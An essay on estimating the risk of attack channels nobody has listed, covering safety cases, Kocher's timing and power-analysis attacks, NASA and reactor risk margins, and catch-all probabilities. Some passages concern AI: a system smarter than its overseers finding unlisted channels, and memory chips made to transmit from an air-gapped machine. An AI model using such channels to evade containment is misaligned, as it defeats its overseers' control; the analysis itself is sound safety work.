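# Estimating the Risk of Attacks Nobody Has Imagined

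## What is an unimagined attack channel?

An attack channel is a route by which an attacker can affect a system or get information out of it, such as an open network port or a night guard who takes bribes. People who assess a system's safety usually list the channels they can think of, put a probability on each and add up the results. An unimagined channel is one that exists but that no defender has listed, so the total leaves out its risk. Nuclear engineers and cryptographers faced this problem decades before anyone tried to estimate the risk from advanced AI. AI developers have an extra reason to worry about it, since a system smarter than the people overseeing it might find channels that they would not.

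### What defenders write down

Security engineers call the full set of channels the attack surface. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. This definition includes points that nobody knows about. An unimagined channel is a point on the surface that the defender hasn't thought of.

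A threat model is the stated set of assumptions about what an attacker can do, know and reach. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a manual for the engineers who write internet standards, say it should identify the threats that concern the designers and rule others out of scope. They think some threats have to be ruled out because a dedicated attacker with enough resources can beat nearly any system. In their own model for the internet, the attacker has almost complete control of the connection between two computers, but neither computer is compromised. A draft model from the OpenID Foundation (2021), which writes standards for logging in to online services, similarly excludes keys leaked through human error. A channel excluded this way doesn't count as unimagined, because somebody thought of it and wrote it down, and readers can object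 to the exclusion.

The later standard from the OpenID Foundation (2025) describes attackers by broad capabilities and expects them to work out the attacks. This is better than listing techniques because designers must then defend against anything those capabilities allow, including attacks nobody has invented yet. It doesn't help when the model omits a capability, as happened in the 1990s with the ability to measure how long a computation takes.

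Lists and threat models feed into the safety case. Following older engineering practice, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and the managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted them. Building a safety case starts with identifying hazards, so a hazard that nobody identifies gets no safeguard and no evidence, and the argument can look complete without it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to advanced AI and says developers should show that the probability of a catastrophe during a deployment is below some threshold, for example 0.1%. The method is hard to transfer because, as *A Structured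 Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out, aviation and nuclear safety cases rely on well-specified boundaries and known failure modes, which generative and agentic AI systems lack.

Some risk always remains after security measures, and NIST calls this *residual risk*. In a well-run safety process, as Feakins and colleagues describe, a particular person, the risk owner, decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. The owner can't make that decision about an attack channel nobody has named. The channel's risk is part of the residual risk, but it is missing from the document the owner signs.

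### Three grades of ignorance

Defenders can fail to know about a channel in ways that differ a good deal in how much past experience helps them.

The mildest case is an unknown flaw of a known kind. Programmers have known for decades that if a program copies incoming data into memory without checking the data's length, an attacker may be able to take control of it. They may not know whether a particular program contains this mistake, but they know what it looks like, have tools to search for it, and can use records of earlier programs to estimate roughly how many such mistakes they are likely to miss.

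An unknown kind of flaw is worse, because nobody looks for it or counts it. Paul Kocher's timing attack exploited a kind of flaw unknown to most of the people who designed cryptography in the early 1990s. They analysed a cipher as a mathematical function that takes in a message and a key and gives out a result. They assumed an attacker could see messages and results, sometimes choose them, and do a great deal of arithmetic. For RSA, a widely used public-key scheme, a direct attack seemed to require factoring a very large number, and Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton credit Kocher with the first attack that avoided this. Kocher first announced his attack publicly on 10 December 1995, when he told a mailing list of cryptography enthusiasts that quite a few existing products were potentially at risk (Kocher 1995, *Announce*). The full paper followed in 1996.

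Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* describes an attack based on how a computer carries out a private-key operation. The computer raises a number y, which the attacker can see, to a secret power x and keeps the remainder after dividing by a public number n. It works through x one binary digit at a time. If the digit is 1, it multiplies a running total by y, and either way it then squares the total. The time each multiplication takes varies slightly with the numbers being multiplied.

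Suppose the attacker has recorded the total computation time for many values of y and already knows the first few digits of x. The attacker can then repeat the victim's computation up to that point and predict, for every y, how long the next step would take if the next digit were 1 and if it were 0. The attacker subtracts each set of predictions from the measured totals and compares how much the remaining times vary. The right guess removes real variation, so the spread shrinks, while a wrong guess subtracts unrelated numbers and makes the spread grow. The attacker keeps the better guess and repeats the process for each remaining digit until the whole key is known. After a wrong digit, none of the later predictions fit, so the attacker can easily notice the mistake, go back and try the other value.

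Kocher tested the statistics on RSAREF, a cryptographic toolkit, running on a 120-megahertz Pentium. A multiplication took about 1,168 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 12, or roughly 1%. Despite this small variation, a correct guess beat an incorrect one in 2,168 of 2,450 comparisons (88.5%) using 250 timings. Theory had predicted 84%. Apart from effort lost on wrong guesses, the attacker needed only about four times as much computation as the victim.

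Adding random delays, the obvious repair, gives limited protection. In Kocher's example, an attack that needs 1,000 measurements needs about 10 million once the machine adds delays with a standard deviation of one second, and cryptographers do not usually consider a 10,000-fold increase adequate. A better repair is to multiply y by a secret random number before the operation and undo the effect afterwards. The attacker then doesn't know what number went in and cannot predict any step. Kocher estimated that this adds two squarings and two multiplications per operation, and did not claim that it provably stops every timing attack. The extra computation is small enough that a designer who had considered timing as a possible attack channel could have included the repair.

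Whether a channel counts as unimagined depends on who is listing the channels. Kocher wrote that people already knew timing could carry data out of a protected area. They intuitively expected it to reveal very little, perhaps how many 1s the key contained. Some engineers therefore knew about the channel but greatly underestimated it, while a cryptographer working purely from the mathematics would not have listed it at all.

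The deepest kind of ignorance is a false assumption about how the world works. Defenders can reason correctly from it and still reach the wrong conclusion. Three years after the timing attack, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun's *Differential Power Analysis* identified one such assumption: designers often supposed that chips handle secrets in a closed, reliable environment. Real chips draw slightly different amounts of current depending on the data they process. An attacker could record the differences with a small resistor in the power line and a device to sample the voltage, which then sold for under $400. The three researchers extracted keys from almost 50 products. The same false assumption hid two seemingly separate flaws, timing and power consumption. It also hid radio emissions, which a simple AM radio can pick up from many cryptographic devices.

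People who unplug a computer from every network similarly assume that a machine without a cable cannot transmit. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an entry in an online encyclopedia on AI alignment, points out that a program can make a computer's memory chips emit signals on mobile-phone frequencies by reading and writing in the right pattern. Defenders can put the machine in a metal cage, but the entry notes that there may be something else they did not think of. A false assumption also makes some of the defenders' figures for the listed channels wrong, because they worked out those figures from the same picture of the world.

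### The sum and its missing term

Take a period of one year. A breach comes either through the listed channels or through at least one that is not on the list; an attack that needs both can count as unlisted. Then

P(breach) ≤ P(breach through listed channels) + P(breach through unlisted channels).

The formula uses "at most" because both events might happen in the same year, and adding the two probabilities counts that case twice. The inequality holds whether or not the channels are independent.

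Reporting only the listed term has the same effect as setting the unlisted term to zero whenever someone compares the reported figure with a limit on total risk. The analyst may feel they have taken no position on the unlisted term. Hardly any security engineer would defend zero if asked, but people seldom ask. Clymer and colleagues, drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, warn that safety arguments often omit important threat models and that evaluators may not notice.

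Risk analysts have debated how to account for unimagined scenarios in nuclear reactor safety. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defined risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. The approach is still in use, and Paté-Cornell (2025) cites it for the practice of computing both the probability and the consequences of failure scenarios. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American analysis of nuclear plant accidents from 1975, had complained that a finite list of scenarios cannot cover the infinite number of possible ones. In Kaplan and Garrick's paraphrase, the critic is worried about "those you haven't thought of", not the identified scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list was incomplete and added a category called "other" for every scenario not listed elsewhere. That category also needs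 a probability, but philosophers disagree about whether a possibility nobody has described can have one.

Kaplan and Garrick also replied that whatever society builds in place of reactors will need a risk analysis too, and that analysis will have the same gap, so it cannot by itself count against reactors. This is a fair point about choosing between options, at least when the gaps are of similar size. It does not help with a safety case, where someone compares a single total with a fixed limit and there is no rival option whose gap would cancel the first.

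Work on the listed channels also doesn't reduce the unlisted term. Arbital describes a builder who puts a password checker inside a fortress, with explosives in the walls, and proves mathematically that the program only answers yes or no. A cryptographer then explains how to get the password from outside. The program compares a guess with the true password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with a correct first character takes very slightly longer to fail. With enough guesses, an attacker can detect the difference statistically, even over a slow network. A thicker wall would have lowered the first term of the sum without changing the second.

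### Why an attacker differs from an accident

Reactor analysts mostly worry about accidents, such as pipes breaking and pumps stopping. The chance of such a failure is roughly the chance that a flaw exists times the chance that ordinary use triggers it, and the second factor can be so small that the flaw hardly matters. An attacker can look for flaws and, after finding one within reach, trigger it every time. For an attack, the second factor is therefore the chance that the attacker finds the flaw and can reach it.

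A flaw that almost never causes an error by chance can still be useful to an attacker, as faulty computer arithmetic shows. A processor that multiplies 64-bit numbers can meet about 3 × 10^38 different pairs. If it gets a single pair wrong, and pairs come up at random, a machine doing a billion multiplications a second will run into the bad pair about once in 10^22 years. For almost any purpose, the flaw doesn't matter. But *Bug Attacks* describes how someone who knows the bad pair can send a chosen message to a machine that decrypts with RSA and recover the full secret key, sometimes from one message. The attack requires a chip with such a flaw. When the cryptographer Adi Shamir first described the idea, Science News' *Mathematical Police Find Security Bug* reported that no chip then in production was known to have one, although Intel's Pentium had shipped with a comparable flaw in 1994.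 Shamir expected more because chips had become so complicated.

Arbital contrasts a bridge builder, who needs one design that stands up, with a security designer, who needs a design that defeats every attack within the opponent's reach. A record of failed attacks does not prove that the next one will fail. The same entry imagines a space probe whose software would crash if seven planets lined up. By this account, NASA's practice is to fix such a bug even though the planets will not line up during the mission and most engineers would be tempted to leave it. The case for fixing it is stronger when there is an attacker, because one who can feed the software false readings could cause the crash without the planets lining up.

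### An invented example: the signing server

A hypothetical software company keeps a signing key on a single server. The key is a secret number used to sign the company's updates, and customers' computers install anything with a valid signature. Anyone who steals the key, or gets the server to sign their own file, can run code on all of those computers. The server is in a locked room and has no network connection. Staff carry each update in on a memory stick and carry the signature out the same way.

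The company's security team has listed twelve channels:

- theft of the server
- theft of a backup
- a bribed operator
- a threatened operator
- an intruder posing as a maintenance worker
- an infected memory stick
- a malicious file slipped in among the genuine updates
- hardware that someone tampered with before delivery
- a doctored operating system
- a bug in the signing software
- a guessable key from a faulty random-number generator
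- a discarded disk that still holds the key

The team estimates that these twelve channels together carry a 0.1% chance of a breach per year. The company's directors will tolerate 1%, but that limit covers breaches by any route, and the team has no estimate for routes outside the twelve. Without one, or some other argument in its place, the team cannot tell the directors whether the server meets the limit.

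## How incomplete have expert risk lists been?

The signing-server team can't count the channels it missed, but it can check how complete other experts' lists have been. Engineers have spent decades listing the ways rockets and nuclear reactors can fail, and some of those machines have since failed for reasons the lists omitted or underrated. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a NASA-funded paper by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, uses these failures to estimate how much risk such lists miss.

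The lists come from probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers add up the probabilities of chains of events that could end in disaster and compare the total with a limit. The probabilities are based largely on data about components. NASA's managers routinely kept reserves of money, time and weight in case their estimates were wrong, but no rule required a reserve on the probability of losing a crew. NASA's safety advisory panel asked for one in its report for 2014.

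Benjamin and colleagues call a risk known if the assessment includes it and engineers understand it. An unknown risk is a scenario nobody has identified. An underappreciated risk is a scenario that engineers have identified but whose importance they underestimate, as some did with Kocher's timing channel. The margin ratio is the sum of the unknown and underappreciated risks divided by the known risk. If the ratio is 4, the true risk is five times the calculated one.

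### The Space Shuttle

Estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle crew varied widely. In 1982 a consulting firm used engineering judgement to put the chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. A year later another firm relied more on failure data and got about 1 in 35. Challenger broke apart on the 25th flight, in 1986. NASA's first in-house assessment, in 1995, gave 1 in 131, and an unpublished one from 1998 gave 1 in 234. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, fuller models gave between 1 in 61 and 1 in 90.

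Benjamin and colleagues based their comparison on hindsight estimates by Hamlin and colleagues rather than on the early figures. Hamlin and colleagues had adjusted the latest full model to the Shuttle's design at each launch, and they put the risk for the first flight at 1 in 12. Benjamin and colleagues then worked out what the model would have given if neither accident had happened. For the two hazards that destroyed the Shuttles, rocket-motor failure and debris strikes during ascent, they used the lower values from the end of the programme. The gap between the two results is their estimate of the risk that engineers had failed to appreciate. Just before the 25th flight, the full risk was about five times what a detailed assessment at the time would have shown, and before the 87th it was about three times.

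The factor of five is the ratio of two calculated risks. Nobody made a detailed assessment in 1986, so the lower figure is a reconstruction. The higher figure comes from a longer list, but both leave out any danger that engineers still hadn't thought of after Columbia. The flight record can't show which figure is more accurate, because exactly one loss in the first 25 flights was about equally likely under either. The chance was about 26% if the risk was 1 in 12 per flight, and about 28% if it was 1 in 60.

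Both accidents came from known risks. Before Challenger, engineers knew that the O-rings sealing the rocket joints could fail in the cold, and before Columbia they knew that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues blame poorly validated models, including the one for foam hitting the front edge of the wing, and overconfidence after earlier successes. They think few unknown risks remained by the first flight, because the design owed a lot to the older Titan rocket and engineers had tested the new parts extensively. The Shuttle's factor of five therefore measures how far people underrated dangers they had identified, and gives no separate figure for unknown risks.

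The analysis also shows that a list can go out of date. The redesign after Challenger cut the calculated risk by about 40%. NASA later stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam to comply with a workplace-safety directive. More foam then struck the orbiter, and the total risk rose by about 80%.

### Other rockets and nuclear reactors

Launch records contain many more failures and need less modelling. Benjamin and colleagues looked at 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1999. For the 15 systems with results for their first five launches, 21 of those 75 launches failed, or 28%. That is about four times the failure rate across every launch of all 19 systems, which was about 7% (251 of 3,665).

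Part of this gap comes from engineers improving parts they knew were weak from the start, rather than from surprises. To separate the two effects, Benjamin and colleagues examined three rocket families. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers built in extreme haste, the total initial risk was about ten times the known part. For the American Atlas, it was about three times the known part, and for Delta the two were roughly equal. Delta's designers had started from an earlier rocket, Thor, and replaced its unreliable parts after it failed in 5 of 10 launches in its first year.

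These ratios are less reliable than the launch counts. Most of the rockets had no probabilistic risk assessment, so there was no list to check against the record. The "known" share is instead inferred from how the failure rate fell over time. Other analysts using the same data got initial failure rates well above and well below these.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 predicted one nuclear core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three accidents with core melting, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate.

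Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a known risk. At Three Mile Island, poor control-room instruments helped turn a fault into a core melt, a factor the Reactor Safety Study had left out of its estimate of how often emergency cooling would fail. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses of the time did not cover. If only Fukushima counts, the accident rate from known risks is about one per 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the study's prediction. On this reading, the study's error came mainly from the risks it left out.

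This estimate rests on only three accidents. If core melts happen at random at a constant rate, a 95% confidence interval puts the true rate between slightly below the prediction and about 12 times the prediction. The count is also debatable. Benjamin and colleagues treat Fukushima as one accident because it had one initiating event, but note that it involved three melts. Counting each melt would raise the factor from four to nearly seven. The prediction was also for American reactors, while two of the three accidents happened elsewhere. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the factor was initially as high as ten, since the first two accidents came within about 4,000 reactor-years. But ending a count soon after an accident tends to exaggerate the rate.

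Reviewers had doubted the study's precision before any of these accidents. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) quotes a 1978 review committee that was "certain that the error bands are understated" but could not say by how much. It also describes a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, where the cables of supposedly separate safety systems ran close together. The fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. This was a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several protections that analysts had counted as independent. An analyst could have listed all five systems, with an accurate failure rate for each, and still badly underestimated the chance of losing them together.

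### From the record to a margin

Benjamin and colleagues turned their findings into guidelines for systems that have not yet operated. They consider a margin ratio of 4 typical of complex systems with little or no operating experience.

| Margin ratio | Conditions | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights or cycles of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Molniya/Soyuz after 125 flights |
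| About 1 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost, inclusive management, familiar technology | Delta, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, with cost and schedule at least level with safety; or heavy time pressure and new technology, but with safety first | Atlas, first 75 flights; a hypothetical Shuttle with its post-Columbia improvements from the start |
| About 4 | Heavy time pressure, new technology, cost or schedule at least level with safety, hierarchical management | Shuttle, first 75 flights; reactors and human error, anecdotally |
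| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, very hierarchical management, technology well beyond past experience | Molniya/Soyuz, first 75 flights |

Most rows are based on a single rocket programme, and the programmes differed in many ways, so the data can't show which condition mattered. Some support comes from outside spaceflight. In early data, initial failure rates were up to 12 times the mature rate for hydro-mechanical devices and up to 6 times for US Army equipment such as helicopters and radar. Benjamin and colleagues halve both numbers to allow for ordinary technical improvement, which leaves total risks of about six and three times the known part. They base the halving on the Shuttle, though, so these figures aren't fully independent of it. They describe the table as a guide to typical sizes and say that most of their data come from space programmes.

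Benjamin and colleagues treat unknown risk as a multiple of known risk, though a fixed addition for every new rocket would be simpler. They argue that repairs often protect against more than the accident that prompted them. After Columbia, astronauts began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, and the same photographs could reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. After Three Mile Island, better control-room displays helped operators with many kinds of fault. If safety work usually has such broad effects, known and unknown risks should fall together. Benjamin and colleagues concede that this fails when a repair is narrow. Thickening the wall of Arbital's fortress would be one example.

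Multiplying also means that an analyst who forgets a major scenario gets a lower known risk, and therefore a smaller allowance for what the analysis missed. To guard against this, the guidelines apply only when the known risk is consistent with full assessments of similar systems that have long operating records. A team working on something without close precedents can't make that comparison.

Two of the three NASA-funded researchers later tried another method. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, add an event called "unknown failure causes" to the model. They start with an estimate of the total risk, based on experience with similar systems, and work backwards. If known and unknown causes operate independently, then

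P(unknown) = (P(total) − P(known)) / (1 − P(known)).

If the known risk is 10% and the total risk is 30%, the unknown risk is about 22%. This is more than the 20% difference because both kinds of cause can occur in the same case. Everett and Dezfuli also treat the inputs as uncertain and use the analysis to revise the estimate of the total risk.

This method needs that first estimate of the total, but not a fixed multiple. For rockets, past failure rates are a reasonable source. The lowest have been around 1 in 200 launches, so Everett and Dezfuli would doubt a claim that a new design fails less than once in 500. They leave open how closely unknown risk follows known risk. Unfamiliar causes may be unrelated to the ones engineers have studied, but a badly run safety programme could increase both kinds of risk.

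### Missing branches

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012) tested whether people who review a risk list notice when something large is missing. It used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes, for a car that would not start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems".

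One group of 93 people saw the full tree. A second group of 29 saw it without the branches for starting system, ignition and mischief, and a third group of 26 saw it without the branches for battery, fuel and other engine problems. The researchers told everyone that the main categories probably did not cover every possibility, then asked them to estimate how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

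People who saw the full tree of reasons a car might not start gave 7.8% to "all other problems". The second group saw a tree with three branches removed. Adding the first group's share for those branches to the 7.8% gives 46.8%, but the second group gave "all other problems" only 14.0%. The third group should have given 61.1% but gave 22.7%, even though its tree left out the battery. Most of the missing share went to the branches that remained. In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely overall to fail to start.

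The researchers repeated the test with garage mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree and gave "other" 6.0%. Another 16 saw the tree without starting system, ignition and mischief, and gave "other" 21.5% when the right figure was 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people. But the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% for the lay people who saw the same tree. The difference is uncertain because the groups were small, but it fits a later finding in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* that people who knew more about the subject were less biased than those who knew less, though they still failed to adjust fully.

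Doctors make the same mistake. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half assigned probabilities to gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half, whose list also included appendicitis and two other diagnoses, gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although logically the two figures should match. The longer list also cut the estimate for gastroenteritis from 31% to 16%.

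Psychologists disagree about the cause. Tversky and Koehler (1994) argue in *Support Theory* that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, so an event seems more likely when someone spells out its parts. The parts may remind people of things they had forgotten, or may simply draw attention. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations: missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure which category a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility).

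*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* offers a rival explanation, that people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. Five studies supported this, and even leading experts in decision analysis showed the bias. But equal shares can't fully explain the car experiment. With four branches, an equal share is 25%, and anyone who started there and moved towards the right answer would have ended above 25%. Both groups of lay people and the mechanics ended below it, so the missing causes must also have been hard to keep in mind.

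Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking broad categories into specific possibilities before judging them. This helps with causes that somebody can name, and a security team could use it to remind reviewers of forgotten channels. But Fischhoff and colleagues found that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important, so a team's figure for "everything else" will depend partly on how the team divides the list.

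The car experiment shows that reviewers can approve a list with large gaps even when the missing items are familiar and they have been told the list is probably incomplete. A reviewer's feeling that a list looks complete is therefore weak evidence that it is. But the experiment can't show how people deal with causes nobody has imagined. Everyone has heard of a flat battery, and the researchers knew the right answer only because another group had seen the full tree.

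### Accidents and attackers

The engineering record suggests that experts assessing new, complex machines have often understated the total risk by a factor of about two to ten. The shortfall can come from missing scenarios or underrated ones, a distinction that matters when estimating the unlisted term alone but not when comparing total risk with a limit. Of the five famous disasters here, the two Shuttle losses and Fukushima came from dangers that engineers had already identified. Only Three Mile Island and Chernobyl involved something that the analyses had left out, and people already knew that instruments can mislead and operators can make mistakes. None of the five depended on a new physical effect, whereas the power-measurement attacks on chips used one that was new to many chip designers.

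All of these failures were also accidental. When a rocket explodes, its engineers know something is wrong and can find and fix the cause. Benjamin and colleagues found that total risk halved about every 40 flights in the early years of the rockets they studied, and they attribute the decline to such repairs. But a server may keep working normally after someone copies its signing key, so the company could go through thousands of signings without noticing a problem and wrongly conclude that the table's margin ratio of 0 applied to it. The record of published ciphers is closer to the company's situation, because other cryptographers deliberately try to break them.

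Attackers also respond to defences. Better guards and stricter checks on memory sticks give a thief more reason to look for another way in, whereas better O-rings did not make foam more likely to fall off the tank. These measures would lower the risk from the twelve listed channels. A fixed margin ratio would then lower the allowance for unlisted channels by the same proportion, even if attackers were now putting more effort into finding one.

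## Can an unstated possibility have a probability?

The multipliers from the rocket and reactor records may not hold for attacks. The signing-server team could instead add a thirteenth line to its list, "something else", and give it a probability like the others. Philosophers call this line the catch-all, the hypothesis that something not on the list is true. It is hard to test because it doesn't predict any particular observation.

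### The missing number in Bayes' rule

Suppose the server has run for ten years and nobody has noticed a breach. To work out how reassuring this is, the team could use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Let L be the hypothesis that the twelve listed channels are the only ones, C the catch-all (at least one more channel exists) and E the ten quiet years. Then

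P(C | E) = P(E | C) P(C) / [P(E | C) P(C) + P(E | L) P(L)],

where P(C | E) means the probability of C given E.

The team can fill in part of this. If the listed channels carry a 0.1% chance of a breach per year, and the company would notice any such breach, the chance of ten quiet years under L is 0.999^10, or about 99%. The team also has to guess a starting probability for C, say 10%. The remaining term is P(E | C), the chance of ten quiet years if an unlisted channel exists. It depends on how easily attackers could find the channel and whether anyone would notice them using it. The team could at least estimate both for a named channel, such as theft of a backup, but it has no basis for estimating either for "something else."

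| Yearly chance of a noticed breach if an unlisted channel exists | Chance of ten quiet years | Probability of an unlisted channel afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 35% | 3.8% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 10% |

The quiet years almost rule out an unlisted channel in the first row but change nothing in the last. The last row would be right if no attacker had found the channel yet, or if a thief had copied the key and kept the theft secret. The team can't use the ten-year record to choose between the rows, because it is the same in all three. Even a firm value for P(C | E) would give only the chance that a channel exists. The directors want the chance of a breach next year, which also depends on who finds the channel.

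### How likely is "something else"?

The statistician George Barnard raised the general problem with Leonard Savage, a leading advocate of personal probabilities, in a 1962 discussion that appears in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). Probabilities have to add up to one, so anyone who assigns them to hypotheses needs a list of every hypothesis that might explain the data. Barnard thought nobody could produce such a list. Savage replied that "something else" would complete it and would usually be rather improbable.

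The philosopher Kyle Stanford's book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) gives a reason to doubt that last part. Scientists often defend a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory was among the candidates. *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”* (Konstantinou, 2022) traces the worry to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked whether anyone could dare to say that no other hypothesis was imaginable. For example, disproving that light is a stream of particles doesn't prove that it is a wave, because it might be something else. *Review of the book Exceeding Our Grasp* (Brigandt, 2007) summarises the historical argument Stanford adds, which is that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported equally well, so today's scientists are probably failing too. Stanford attributes these failures to the human mind,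 which he considers badly suited to exhausting the serious alternatives. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* quotes him on this point but disputes other parts of his theory.

Stanford's argument also applies to a security team that lists the ways into a server, closes each one and declares the server safe, because the team is arguing by elimination. Philosophers who trust science more reply that the well-supported parts of old theories often survive when the rest is replaced. That doesn't help a defender much. Kocher's timing attack, for example, got the key even though the mathematics of RSA remained sound. But Stanford's history doesn't include a rate, so it is a good reason not to set the catch-all probability near zero but doesn't show whether 5% or 50% would be better.

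### Leaving the number blank

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested keeping the catch-all without assigning it a probability. He later conceded, in a reply to the philosopher Paul Teller, that the wider case for his approach to scientific inference had weaknesses, but other philosophers continued to use a catch-all with no assigned probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, developed this idea into a full theory, which they call open-minded Bayesianism.

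In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five tests come back positive, which has a chance of 1 in 10 billion in a careful kitchen and about 1 in 3,000 in a careless one. If the inspector considered both kinds of kitchen equally likely at first, a careless one is now more than three million times as likely as a careful one. But the result is unlikely under both explanations, and the inspector thinks of a third: the test strips were contaminated, which would make five positives certain.

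Before that idea arrives, let τ be the unknown starting probability of the catch-all and x the unknown chance of five positives if the catch-all is true. The two stated hypotheses share what remains, 1 − τ, equally. Then

P(careless | five positives) = ½(1 − τ) × 0.00032 / [½(1 − τ) × (0.00032 + 10^−10) + τx].

Nobody can evaluate this formula, because τ and x are blank. The inspector can still divide it by the formula for a careful kitchen, which has the same denominator and the same factor of ½(1 − τ). Both cancel, leaving the ratio of 0.00032 to 10^−10, whatever the values of τ and x. If the inspector later thinks of contaminated strips and gives them the same starting probability as each of the other explanations, she finds by the same method that they are 3,125 times as likely as a careless kitchen.

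Leaving τ blank also avoids a problem that the philosopher John Earman raised. Suppose the catch-all starts at 10% and each newly discovered possibility takes half of the catch-all's remaining probability. After five discoveries the catch-all is down to 0.3%, so a team that had been surprised five times would assign a lower probability to further surprises than a team that had never been surprised.

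Under the usual conditions, someone who follows Bayes' rule will eventually settle on the true hypothesis. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded version loses this guarantee, and offers a modified one that keeps a form of it.

For a safety case, the bigger drawback is that the method can only compare stated hypotheses with one another. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this. Their method gives people probabilities to use on the supposition that the truth is among the hypotheses they have stated. It could help the signing-server team decide whether to worry more about bribery or infected memory sticks. But the directors' limit is on the total risk, and the ranking of the twelve channels would be the same whether τ were 0.1% or 99%.

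### When the list grows

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2010) argue in *Reverse Bayesianism* that when somebody discovers a new possibility, the ratios between the old probabilities should stay the same. Suppose the team thinks the next breach has a 20% chance of coming from a bribed operator and a 10% chance of coming from a faulty random-number generator. It then learns that attackers can read keys from a chip's power consumption, and gives that method a 10% chance. The old probabilities all shrink by a tenth, so bribery falls to 18% and the faulty generator to 9%, and bribery is still twice as likely.

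Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, a book on reasoning with unknown possibilities, show that this can't be a general rule. In one example, someone sees their partner, who was supposed to be working late, going into their best friend's house. They conclude that the two are having an affair. Then another friend points out that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. Merely thinking of the party makes an affair less likely compared with innocent friendship, although the person had already considered both. The signing-server team could be in the same position. If the chip's designers overlooked the power leak, they may also have made mistakes in the random-number generator, so 9% may be too low. The ratios should stay fixed only when the new possibility has no bearing on the old ones, and a discovery that overturns an assumption about how chips work often does affect them.

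These rules apply after a discovery, but a safety case needs a probability beforehand. *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014), also by Karni and Vierø, describes how a person could have one. A patient chooses between two medicines, each of which may succeed, fail or do something nobody has thought of. The patient can fully describe only four of the nine possible combinations of outcomes, but can still bet on the other five. Someone who is indifferent between receiving $100 if an unforeseen side effect occurs and having a 5% chance of $100 is treating the unforeseen side effect as 5% likely. The model also gives the unknown outcome a value, which is low for people who fear surprises and high for people who enjoy them. After a discovery, the probability of further surprises can rise or fall. For example, mapping a coastline leaves less to find, whereas the discovery of DNA's structure raised questions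 that nobody had been able to ask.

So people can behave as if an unstated possibility has a probability. Their bets show what they believe, but those beliefs may be badly wrong. Karni and Vierø also require that someone can eventually settle every bet. That is usually possible for a bet on a side effect, but not for a bet on a theft that nobody ever notices.

Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) take the harder line that possibilities that never enter the imagination cannot be the subject of probability judgments. This seems right about particular channels. Someone who had never thought of measuring a chip's power consumption could not have given that attack a probability. But the team can describe the event it fears without naming the channel, as somebody obtaining the key or a forged signature by a route outside the twelve. If that happened and was discovered, everyone would agree that it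 had happened.

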